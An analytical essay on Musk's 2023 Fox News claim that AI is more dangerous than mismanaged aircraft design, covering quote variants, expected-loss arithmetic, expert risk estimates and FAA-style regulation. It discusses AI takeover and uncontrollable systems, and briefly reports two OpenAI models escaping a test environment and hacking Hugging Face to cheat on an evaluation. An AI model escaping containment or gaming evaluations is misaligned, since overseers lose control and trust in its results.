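# Elon Musk's 2023 claim that AI is more dangerous than mismanaged aircraft design

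## What Musk said on Fox News in April 2023

In April 2023 the businessman Elon Musk told a Fox News audience that artificial intelligence (AI) was more dangerous than badly managed aircraft design or bad car production because it had a "non-trivial" chance of destroying civilization. He wanted the US government to regulate AI before a disaster rather than after one. Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and he had bought the social network Twitter the previous October. His interviewer was Tucker Carlson, a conservative commentator whose evening show drew an average of 3.3 million viewers in March 2023, the most in cable news, according to a Fox News press release (2023). The channel parted ways with Carlson a week after the first broadcast (Bauder, 2023, *‘Network of Lies’ author Brian Stelter says Tucker Carlson’s sacking ‘will have profound consequences’*).

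### The setting

AI was in the news that spring because of ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI had released on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text how to produce its own. Musk helped to found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it more money than any other early donor and left its board in 2018, according to *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023). He later objected when OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took billions of dollars from Microsoft. In March 2023 he incorporated his own AI company, X.AI.

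The open letter was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, and Musk was among its first signatories. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Other AI work could continue. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to one quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signatories also called for new regulatory authorities for AI. They asked readers whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization", which is close to what Musk told Carlson three weeks later.

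Kahn counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, including the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. He also noticed that the letter did not define the "power" of a model or explain how anyone would verify a pause. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called the moratorium "a terrible idea" that only governments could enforce. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton thought the letter would feed hype about AI and draw attention away from harms already happening. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he agreed with "parts of the thrust" but did not think a letter was the best way to pursue them, Fox News reported.

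Musk and Carlson recorded their conversation on Thursday 13 April, according to a photo caption in *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023), an Associated Press story published by Fortune. On Friday 14 April, Fox News released a preview clip containing the aircraft sentence and quoted the sentence in a story. The channel's Sunday program showed the excerpt again that weekend, according to DePaolo's *Elon Musk Claims the US Government Had ‘Full Access’*. Musk kept discussing AI on Twitter, where he agreed with another user that it would hit people "like an asteroid" and wrote that he had used his only private meeting with President Obama to urge AI regulation (Mollman, *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people ‘like an asteroid’*, 2023).

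Fox News broadcast the first part at 8 p.m. Eastern time on Monday 17 April and the second at the same time on Tuesday. The aircraft sentence aired on Monday, although The Daily Wire's *Elon Musk Warns Of Grave Danger That AI Could Pose To Humanity* gives Tuesday as the day of the interview. By the time it aired, the sentence had been circulating for three days, and people who saw it over the weekend saw the comparison without Musk's surrounding argument.

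### The sentence, part by part

*Elon Musk warns AI could cause ‘civilization destruction’*, by CNN reporters Duffy and Maruf, has the fullest printed version of Musk's remark. He called AI "more dangerous than, say, mismanaged aircraft design", and listed "production maintenance" and "bad car production" alongside it. He said this was true "in the sense that it is, it has the potential" for "civilization destruction". Before naming that outcome, he qualified its probability: "however small one may regard that probability, but it is non-trivial".

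Musk compared AI with bad practice in designing, building and maintaining machines, in industries close to his own, rather than with flying or driving as such, or with war or disease. ("Production maintenance" is an odd phrase, and he may have meant production *or* maintenance.) He specified "mismanaged" aircraft design and "bad" car production, but used no adjective for AI. Halon (2023), in *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight*, wrote that Musk feared destruction if AI was "mismanaged". That is a reasonable guess at his view, since he went on to argue for oversight, but it is milder than his sentence.

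Musk used "in the sense that" to limit "more dangerous" to one respect: AI's worst possible outcome was far worse than that of faulty aircraft. He did not claim that AI had killed more people, or that it would do so in a typical year. With "however small one may regard that probability", he conceded that a skeptic might put the chance very low, but he also called it "non-trivial", a term engineers and mathematicians use for something too large to ignore.

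Musk claimed only that AI could destroy civilization and that the chance of this was not negligible. He put no number on it and gave no time frame, so he could have meant the chance per year, per century or over the whole future. He also didn't define "civilization destruction", which could mean human extinction or a collapse that most people survive.

### The argument around it

Musk told Carlson that chimpanzees are stronger and more agile than people, but that humans have the advantage because they are smarter, and AI would surpass them in intelligence. He then asked what would happen when "something vastly smarter than the smartest person" arrived in silicon form, as the Observer-Reporter quoted him. An AI much more capable than the cleverest human at nearly all mental work is usually called a superintelligence.

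Musk left his own question unanswered, saying the outcome was very hard to predict. He called the event "the singularity" and compared it to a black hole "because you don't know what happens after that". Writers on technology use the word for the point at which machines advance beyond human understanding. They borrowed it from physics, where it means the place where the equations stop giving usable answers. Unpredictability alone doesn't make the outcome bad. The reason for pessimism comes from his chimpanzee example, which suggests that the less intelligent party does not get to decide how things turn out. Musk drew the modest conclusion that people should be cautious with AI and that there should be "some government oversight because it is a danger to the public".

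Musk said that governments usually regulate after something terrible has happened, and that with AI this might be too late because "the AI may be in control at that point". Carlson asked whether AI could "reach a point where you couldn't turn it off" and make decisions for people. "Yeah, absolutely," Musk replied, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Elon Musk Tells Tucker Carlson AI Could ‘Absolutely’ Take Control Of Civilization*.

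Musk's most alarming line came in the same exchange. The Daily Caller's caption to a clip embedded in the Washington Examiner's report gives his answer to Carlson's question about switching AI off as "That's definitely where things are headed. For sure!" Another caption, reproduced in the blog post *Elon Details More Dangers of AI, Gov't Intrusion Into Our Twitter DMs* (2023), has "the way things are headed", so the exact wording is a little uncertain. The National Review omitted Carlson's question and ran the answer straight on from the remark about regulating too late. The topic stays the same, but readers can't tell that Carlson had asked only what was "conceivable" and that Musk's answer was much stronger.

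In this answer, Musk was sure that AI was heading toward systems people cannot switch off. In the aircraft sentence, he said only that the chance of AI destroying civilization was not trivial. Combining the two statements produces a forecast of certain doom, which he did not make. He also did not treat the loss of control as settled. In the second part, he said the government might want a plan for cutting the power to data centers, and that if software commands failed, "we probably want to have some kind of hardware off switch", as Halon reported.

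When Carlson pressed for specifics, Musk talked about persuasion rather than weapons. He imagined a superintelligent AI that writes extremely well, keeps learning what convinces people, and goes on Twitter and Facebook to shift public opinion in a harmful direction. "How would we even know?" he asked, according to The Daily Wire. On the second night he applied the idea to elections. He expected people to use AI as a campaign tool, and thought that with a clever enough AI it would become unclear who was using whom. He did not explain how manipulated opinion would lead to the end of civilization, which is the weakest part of the case he made on air.

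Musk also told Carlson where his worry came from. Years earlier, he used to stay at the house of Larry Page, a cofounder of Google, and argue with him late into the night about AI safety. Musk said Page wanted a "digital god" as soon as possible and called him a "speciesist" for putting humans first. The Christian Post's *Elon Musk says Google co-founder wanted to build AI 'digital god'* gives this account some outside support, noting that the physicist Max Tegmark described such a quarrel, at a party in 2015, in his book *Life 3.0*. Musk said he agreed with Page about AI's potential for good, but that with a radical new technology one should act to "maximize the probability that it will do good" and minimize the probability of harm. He also reasoned in terms of probability when he compared AI to aircraft design, but gave no figures.

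### How the wording changed in print

Reporters did not agree on the sentence, even in quotation marks.

| Where it appeared | How it gives the odds | How it gives the outcome | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy and Maruf, CNN | "however small", "non-trivial" | "civilization destruction" | keeps Musk's stumble |
| Fox News, preview story | "however small", "non-trivial" | "civilization destruction" | removes the stumble |
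| DePaolo | "however small", "non-trivial" | "civilizational destruction" | "potential for", not "potential of" |
| Washington Examiner | "however small", "nontrivial" | "civilization destruction" | omits "in the sense that" |
| National Review | "nontrivial" only | "civilizational destruction" | adds "perhaps"; omits "in the sense that" |

Musk probably said "civilization destruction". That phrase is clumsier, so an editor would be tempted to smooth it, and it appears in the version that preserves his stumble. Fox News printed "civilizational" in a story published before Monday's broadcast and changed "non-trivial" to "not trivial", but neither difference alters the meaning.

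The *National Review* version alters Musk's statement in two ways. It says "perhaps more dangerous", which makes him sound tentative about a comparison he stated flatly. It also omits "however small", his concession about the odds, so he sounds surer of the danger than he was.

Paraphrases strayed further from what Musk said. Fox News paraphrased him as calling AI more dangerous than "any flawed vehicle", and Teslarati's *Here’s what Elon Musk and Tucker Carlson will talk about* used "any flawed car on the road". Comparing AI to a single vehicle makes Musk's claim look easier to defend than it is, because one defective car can kill a handful of people, whereas a manufacturer with bad practices can put the same defect into thousands. The Associated Press story in Fortune added rockets, which Musk's sentence about aircraft does not mention, and replaced civilization with humanity, which suggests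 extinction.

According to the Associated Press, Musk said he was a "big fan" of *regulating* AI, though some coverage reported that he was a big fan of AI itself. The AP's version fits far better with the rest of the interview, in which he described himself as a long-standing advocate of sensible rules.

### The 2017 version

Musk had made much the same comparison almost six years earlier. On 15 July 2017, he took questions from Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, before an audience of state governors in Providence, Rhode Island, at the final session of the National Governors Association's *NGA 2017 Summer Meeting*. He called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", unlike car accidents, airplane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food. According to the transcript in the e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, he said those hazards "were harmful to certain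 sets of people within society" but did not harm society as a whole.

Musk had already made much of the 2023 argument to the governors in 2017. He told them that regulating AI only after a disaster would be too late. He pointed to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft and licenses commercial rocket launches, as a regulator that few people would want to abolish. He conceded that being regulated is "not fun", a phrase he repeated to Carlson. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017) reported that he also described a similar way AI could cause harm, saying it "could start a war by doing fake news" and forged emails.

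In 2017 Musk compared AI to accidents and bad products, which harm the public directly. In 2023 he instead named the corporate failures behind such harms. He left food and drugs out of the comparison, though he mentioned their regulators elsewhere in the interview. He also omitted his earlier distinction between harm to some people and harm to everyone, so viewers had to work out for themselves why the destruction of civilization is a different kind of harm from an airliner crash.

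The largest change is in how Musk described the odds. He told the governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilization and did not say how likely the worst outcome was. He acknowledged to Carlson that the chance might be small, but still said AI was more dangerous. The later claim is easier to accept at first, but it makes the comparison depend on how to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss against the near-certainty of much smaller ones.

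## Does the comparison with aircraft and cars hold?

"More dangerous" could mean that AI's worst outcome is worse than that of a badly designed aircraft, or that AI has the larger expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Musk limited his claim to the worst case with the words "in the sense that". He did not give Carlson a probability, which a claim about expected loss would need.

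If AI can destroy civilization, Musk's remark is true of the worst case, since no airliner or car can do that. But this is a low standard, which nuclear war also meets. Carlson made a stronger comparison when he summed up Musk's view on *Fox & Friends*, calling AI "as dangerous as nuclear weapons", according to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) recounts that in May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Those comparisons are more informative about how bad AI might be. Aircraft and cars suited Musk's purpose better because governments already regulate them.

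### The arithmetic

Expected loss puts rare disasters and frequent accidents on one scale. A catastrophe with probability *p* that would kill *N* people has an expected loss of *p* × *N* deaths. This equals the expected loss from a hazard that kills *D* people when *p* = *D* / *N*, the break-even probability. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is higher than this, AI is the more dangerous of the two. The calculation counts only deaths and starts from the most extreme reading of Musk's claim, that the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, about 8.2 billion people.

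The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, are a fair example of mismanaged aircraft design. Flight-control software acting on false sensor readings repeatedly pushed the nose of each plane down, and 346 people died. That is about 1 death for every 24 million people in a world population of 8.2 billion.

The break-even probability is much higher for road traffic. The World Health Organization counts about 1.19 million road deaths a year, which puts it at about 1 in 6,900 a year. But Musk spoke of "bad car production", and most road deaths have more to do with speed, alcohol or dangerous roads than with how the car was built. If manufacturing defects caused one road death in fifty, a figure used here only for illustration, the break-even probability would fall to about 1 in 345,000 a year.

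| Hazard | Deaths | Break-even if AI kills everyone | Break-even if AI kills a tenth of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX crashes | 346 in total | 1 in 24 million | 1 in 2.4 million |
| Bad car production (assumed share) | 23,800 a year | 1 in 345,000 a year | 1 in 34,000 a year |
| All road traffic | 1.19 million a year | 1 in 6,900 a year | 1 in 690 a year |

People usually state AI risk over decades or give no period, so comparing it with a yearly death toll requires converting it to an annual risk. If the risk is the same every year, a total probability *P* over *T* years corresponds to an annual probability of 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*). A 10% risk over 30 years is about 0.35% a year. Multiplying that by the world population of 8.2 billion gives an expected 29 million deaths a year, or 24 times the number of road deaths.

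Many people would also count a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity as the destruction of civilization. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a forecasting survey that uses a similar threshold, events that kill more than 10% of the world's population. If the risk of such a catastrophe is the same 10% over 30 years, expected deaths drop to 2.9 million a year, which is still more than double the road toll. For AI to match road deaths over those 30 years, the total risk would have to be about 0.4% if the catastrophe killed everyone and about 4% if it killed a tenth of humanity.

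### Musk's own odds

On CNBC on 16 May 2023, a month after the Carlson interview, Musk said there was a strong probability that AI would bring "an age of abundance" and "some chance that it goes wrong and destroys humanity", according to The Hill's *Musk* (2023). He said, "Hopefully, that chance is small, but it's not zero." "Destroys humanity" is more definite than "civilization destruction", but he still gave no figure for the probability.

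At an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024, Musk said AI was "most likely going to be great", but that there was a chance, which "could be 10% to 20%, that it goes bad". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*, also quotes him calling AI "a significant existential threat", so he probably meant something close to the outcome he warned of in 2023. He didn't define "goes bad" or say when it might happen. If he meant that everyone would die within 30 years, the upper figure would imply about 61 million expected deaths a year.

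In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, tried to find out whether Musk still believed this. She reminded him that the year before he had put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. He answered that the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided to "look on the bright side". She asked again, and he talked about the heat death of the universe in the very distant future. Then she asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20% chance of blowing up and killing him.

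Asked about a rocket, Musk replied, "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it," according to a machine transcript of The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). The transcript in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) has "Yes, but you can't do anything about it". 赵, in *马斯克最新访谈*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, took this as a plain yes and put it in the headline. Musk may have meant less than that, because he also changed the question from a rocket that a passenger can decline to board to a ride that nobody can refuse. According to a summary published with *Elon Musk on AI*, he maintained the 10 to 20% estimate, but in the exchange itself he said only that the risk wasn't zero.

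The rocket question is close to the 2023 comparison, but it states a probability. An important difference is that an astronaut volunteers and risks his own life, so Musk's willingness to fly would not show that the same odds are acceptable for 8.2 billion people who have not agreed to them.

He also told Minton Beddoes that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years. In 2023 he had cited loss of control as the reason for alarm. By 2026 he considered it probable and placed his hopes in the AI's values, saying that a truth-seeking and curious AI would foster humanity. His estimate of the probability of disaster therefore depends mostly on how a superintelligence would treat people once it was in charge, and he has no evidence about that beyond what he called the view of his "biological neural net".

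Musk's forecasts have a mixed record in his own industry. In the May interview, he told CNBC (2023) that fully self-driving Teslas looked likely that year, which proved wrong, and admitted to "somewhat of a pathological optimism". This is a reason not to rely on the exact figure in his 10 to 20% estimate, but not a reason to lower it, since an optimist might be expected to understate a danger. He has since said that AI can take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

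### What researchers and forecasters estimate

In the newest survey of AI researchers, published in November 2026, more than half of respondents wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). That result is an opinion about policy, not the probability needed to compare AI's danger with that of aircraft and cars.

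The usual reference for estimates of the risk from AI is still the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0 to 70%.

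The median describes a typical respondent, while a minority with very high estimates pulls up the mean. Someone who trusted every respondent equally would use the mean to calculate expected loss. Both numbers cover disempowerment as well as extinction, and people could survive permanently losing control of their future, so treating 5% as the chance that everyone dies overstates what the researchers predicted.

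Other estimates are much further apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, for the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Musk at 10 to 30%. In September 2026, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic gave a figure above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with unusually good records on short-range questions) gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%.

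The next table converts some of these estimates into expected deaths. It spreads the undated ones over 30 years and the superforecasters' figure over the 78 years to 2100.

| Estimate | Expected deaths a year if everyone dies | If a tenth of humanity dies |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, lower figure: 10% | 29 million | 2.9 million |
| Researchers, median: 5% | 14 million | 1.4 million |
| Superforecasters, median: 0.38% | 400,000 | not applicable (extinction only) |
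| LeCun: below 0.01% | below 27,000 | below 2,700 |

Musk's claim holds up better against bad car production than against road traffic as a whole. On the superforecasters' odds of extinction, AI's expected death toll is lower than that of traffic but far higher than the 23,800 deaths a year assumed for manufacturing defects. Even LeCun's upper limit for the risk gives roughly the same toll as those defects if everyone dies. If the researchers' 5% covers a century rather than 30 years, the expected toll falls to 4.2 million deaths a year, or to 420,000 if a tenth of humanity dies, which is well below the road toll.

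### Can anyone know the odds?

Crash rates are calculated from past crashes, but no AI catastrophe has ever happened, so AI has no equivalent rate. Arvind Narayanan, who had criticized the pause letter, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can price car insurance from records of millions of accidents, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from craters and orbits. Anyone estimating the chance that AI ends civilization has no such record and no established theory, and so must rely on personal judgment. Nobody can test a forecaster's skill at predicting such an event either, because it can happen only once.

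The disputes over the 2023 survey bear this out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited. He read the questions and declined, because many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", he told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The survey's lead author replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that misunderstandings had led people to underrate its methods. Better methods would not settle the matter, since a perfectly run poll still collects guesses. Many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

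Repetition can also make numbers of this kind seem more authoritative. Kauk asked 241 language models the survey question and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks this apparent consensus is unlikely to reflect independent judgments, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* concedes that nobody has an objective probability but argues that expert estimates are still useful for setting priorities. The break-even method partly supports this argument, because it does not require a precise estimate. A government that cannot tell 2% from 20% can still ask whether the risk over 30 years is above 0.4%, the level at which expected deaths from AI would equal those from all road traffic if an AI catastrophe killed everyone. A government that refuses to give a number and does nothing is still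 acting as though the risk were low enough to ignore.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still seriously weakens the expected-loss reading. Aircraft engineers also estimate the odds of failures that have never happened, but they build those estimates from tests of parts whose behavior they understand. Nobody can yet do that for a superintelligence. The objection is weaker against the worst-case reading, which requires only that the probability of catastrophe not be negligible.

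### Very small chances of very large harms

The very low break-even probability for the 737 MAX creates a problem, because the comparison depends on whether the chance of an unprecedented event is 1 in 24 million or 1 in 24 billion, and nobody can tell. And if a terrible enough outcome makes up for any improbability, the same reasoning can justify almost anything. In an extreme version, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands a wallet and threatens to use magic powers to harm trillions of people if the owner refuses. An owner who simply multiplies probability by harm may have to hand it over.

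Musk's insistence that the chance was "non-trivial" partly answers this objection. It works for people who accept something like the researchers' 5%, since societies routinely insure against smaller risks, but not for someone who agrees with LeCun. A large expected loss also doesn't mean that a given policy would help. A policy saves lives in expectation only if it lowers the risk, though even a cut from 5% to 4.9% would save a great many.

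### What the comparison leaves out

Musk compared a whole technology with failures of management. A stricter comparison would be between mismanaged AI and mismanaged aircraft design, or between AI and aviation. The first hardly changes the result, because the worst outcome of mismanaged AI is still far worse than a crash. The second is less one-sided than it looks, because aviation includes the bombers that carry nuclear weapons.

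A better defense of the uneven wording is that engineers know how to build a safe airliner, but no one has shown how to keep control of a superintelligence. It therefore makes sense to blame management for a fatal design flaw in an airliner, while a careful AI company might fail as badly as a careless one. Kauk's models gave loss of control as the most likely cause of a catastrophe in 88% of answers and organizational failures in 1%, which fits this distinction, although they were probably repeating what people have written. If this defense is right, AI would be dangerous even when well managed, and Musk had good reason not to apply "mismanaged" to it. The good management he wanted from a regulator might also not be enough.

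Musk also left out the benefits of AI. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports how likely researchers considered five possible long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. On average, they gave a 52% probability to the two good outcomes and 27% to the two bad ones, including 9% for "extremely bad". But Musk left out the benefits of flying and driving as well, and a useful thing can be dangerous. Benefits matter once someone proposes to slow AI down, because a delay could also postpone advances such as life-saving medicines.

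By July 2026 Musk was emphasizing the benefits of AI, and told The Economist that people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if one existed, "because the most likely outcome is incredible abundance for all". In 2023 he had argued that AI could lead to an outcome too bad to risk, even if it was improbable. The most likely outcome isn't enough to show that a risk is acceptable. If an airliner had a 10% chance of crashing on each flight, most flights would land safely, but regulators wouldn't let airlines sell tickets for it.

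### No second attempt

A plane crash kills the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, but everyone else can find out what went wrong. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators around the world grounded the fleet, and Boeing had to change the software before the plane could carry passengers again. Aviation became safe largely through this kind of investigation and repair. The process is far from perfect, since the second crash killed 157 people less than five months after the first, before the software had been fixed.

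If AI destroyed civilization, there might be nobody left to investigate and no institutions to apply the lessons. Expected loss doesn't account for this. By that measure, a 1 in 6,900 chance that everyone dies this year is as bad as the certainty of 1.19 million road deaths, but after the road deaths there would still be a society able to build safer cars. Expected loss also leaves out all the later generations that extinction would prevent from existing. This difference holds without an exact probability, and even if the complaint about Musk's uneven wording is right, as long as the catastrophe is possible and would be close to total. If most people survived a collapse, they could learn from it, despite terrible losses.

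Smaller AI failures may also serve as warnings before a larger one. If so, developers could learn from them much as aircraft engineers learn from crashes, and waiting for evidence before regulating would be less reckless than Musk suggested. The worry behind his remark is that a system might behave well until it was too capable to switch off, in which case developers would have learned little about that failure from the earlier ones.

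## The regulator Musk proposed, and what became of the idea

If a single AI failure could end civilization, rules written after it would come too late. Musk therefore used part of the Carlson interview to describe the regulator he wanted. The agency would first seek "insight into AI", then ask companies for their views, and only then move to "proposed rule-making", according to a CNN report that KTVZ republished. PYMNTS quoted Musk as saying that the major AI companies would "probably, hopefully" accept the rules, if only "grudgingly".

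Musk had separated insight from oversight years earlier, in remarks that Fortune (2017) printed, saying officials should "understand what's going on, and then decide what rules are appropriate". At the insight stage, an agency would need access to the laboratories and staff who can interpret test results, but it would not yet forbid anything. It would then consult the companies, which know most about their own systems. In rulemaking, the usual US procedure for making binding rules, an agency publishes a draft, anyone may comment, and the agency must answer the serious comments before it issues a final version, which companies can still challenge in court.

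Musk did not say what legal powers the agency would have, which AI systems its rules would cover, or what would happen to a company that broke them. Without the power to demand information, the agency would learn only what companies chose to tell it. He also did not address other countries, although a US rule would not bind a Chinese laboratory.

### Acting before a disaster

Musk had argued for early regulation well before he told Carlson that AI "may be in control" by the time rules arrived. In the 2019 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Elon Musk*, he said that a rule or an agency usually follows years after something terrible happens and the public is outraged. He gave the example of seatbelts. He said the car industry fought the requirement "tooth and nail" even though people had known for a decade or more that belts would save many lives, and that hundreds of thousands probably died as a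 result.

That total looks too high. Roughly 440,000 people died on US roads in the ten years before 1968, when federal law first required seatbelts in new cars, and a belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death by a little under half. Even if all the dead had been in cars and would have worn belts, a decade's delay would have caused fewer than 200,000 deaths. Musk's point about delay still holds, but the example applies less well to AI, because carmakers were resisting a fix that already existed and nobody has yet invented one for superintelligence. An early AI regulator might therefore have to demand something engineers can't yet specify.

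Congress did not create the FAA until 1958, after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in June 1956, killing all 128 people aboard.

Musk complained to Fridman that the government "moves very slowly", yet the agency he proposed would study and consult before it proposed anything. If AI advances as fast as he believes, the agency could still be preparing when its rules were needed.

### The FAA as a model

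Musk had in mind something like the FAA and its relationship with aerospace companies, according to a CNBC report that Newsio republished. The FAA approves an airliner in stages. The manufacturer first shows, through analysis and ground and flight tests, that the design meets published safety standards, and the FAA then issues a type certificate. A production certificate confirms that the factory can build every copy to the approved design, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.

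If a dangerous fault turns up later, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying the aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. It cannot write rules, but it is independent of the FAA and can criticize it freely. Musk's outline had no equivalent of the certificates, the mandatory fixes or the investigator. The investigator might be the easiest to copy, since it needs access to records and staff rather than a finished theory of how AI fails.

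Certification depends on tests that manufacturers and regulators both accept. An airliner's maker has to show that a full cabin can empty in 90 seconds through half the exits, and that any failure that would destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. Crash records and tests of parts can support such a figure. An AI company can test whether a model will help someone build a weapon, but it has no accepted way to estimate from a good result how likely the model is to behave well later.

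AI also changes much faster than aircraft. The FAA took about five years to certify the 737 MAX. In July 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez noted in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all released new models within the previous month.

The FAA has another approach, which Musk knows better from running SpaceX. For each commercial rocket launch, its staff calculate the risk to "uninvolved" members of the public, as ProPublica explains. The mission can fail, and the rocket can even blow up, as long as nobody gets hurt. This approach might suit AI developers, who also learn from failures, but they would need somewhere safe to fail. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation.

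### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Musk named no manufacturer when he referred to "mismanaged aircraft design", but the 737 MAX is a warning for his proposal. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so federal law lets it appoint a manufacturer's own employees to check compliance on its behalf. The FAA left much of this work on the MAX to Boeing staff. During development, Boeing gave the plane's new flight-control software more power to push the nose down and let a single faulty sensor trigger it. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for training standards about how the software worked, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

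The FAA also made a mistake. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second plane crashed. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020.

An AI agency would be even more tempted to delegate, because so many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. If it relied on those companies to explain the technology, draft its rules and then carry out the checks, it would repeat the FAA's arrangement with Boeing without the FAA's decades of experience.

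### Regulating jets before they exist

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought regulation of this kind was premature, and he also used aircraft analogies. Discussing the pause letter with Andrew Ng, he asked how anyone could "design safe jet engines if you haven't invented the airplane yet", according to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. In October 2023 he told the Financial Times that regulating leading AI models would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925. In the same interview, reposted by Today in the Markets, he said debate about existential risk should wait until there was a design that could at least match a cat's ability to learn.

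LeCun accepted that governments should regulate AI products that endanger the public, as they do drugs, cars and airplanes, but he wanted them to leave research alone. He drew the opposite lesson from Musk's example, telling Ng that the first cars had no seatbelts and poor brakes, and that people made them safer step by step. He expected developers to try AI products on a small scale and withdraw any that did real harm. Ng added that governments can order companies to shut down their servers, whereas nobody can recall an escaped virus.

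LeCun and Musk therefore disagree mainly about what the first serious AI failure would be like. LeCun's gradual method should work, as it did for cars, if the failure is small and an operator can still switch the system off, but Musk fears a system that nobody can switch off.

Musk could have given a better reply on air by citing aviation history. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, when airliners had propellers and carried few passengers, and federal officials were certifying aircraft by the following year. When jet airliners arrived in the 1950s, the country already had inspectors, test standards and crash investigators. LeCun is right that nobody in 1926 could have written sensible rules for jet engines, but an agency whose first job is to gain insight doesn't need to write rules that far ahead.

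LeCun's distinction between products and research has also become harder to defend. The Hugging Face attack began during a company's own testing, so a rule that covered only products on sale would not have applied. LeCun, now executive chairman of AMI Labs (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*), still argued at a United Nations event in 2026 that fears about AI were overblown, according to Belshaw's summary of his speech (2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*).

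### Rules that suit the biggest companies

LeCun also suspected the motives of the leading companies. "They want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety," he said, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to control the agency meant to regulate it. Musk's outline is vulnerable to this. If the major players have to find the rules acceptable, they can hold out for rules that they already meet and that a new competitor can't afford to meet.

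Musk knew about the problem of regulatory capture and had told Fridman that the tobacco industry's long fight against regulation showed "how pernicious" it could be. In his defense, "grudgingly" implies rules that would burden the companies, and a regulator can ask for their opinion without needing their consent. Rulemaking also lets academics, small companies and the public object. The lack of a threshold in his proposal matters partly because one that covered only frontier models would spare most startups. None of this would help much if the agency had no experts of its own to tell a real technical objection from a self-serving one.

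### From a "Department of AI" to a fight with the FAA

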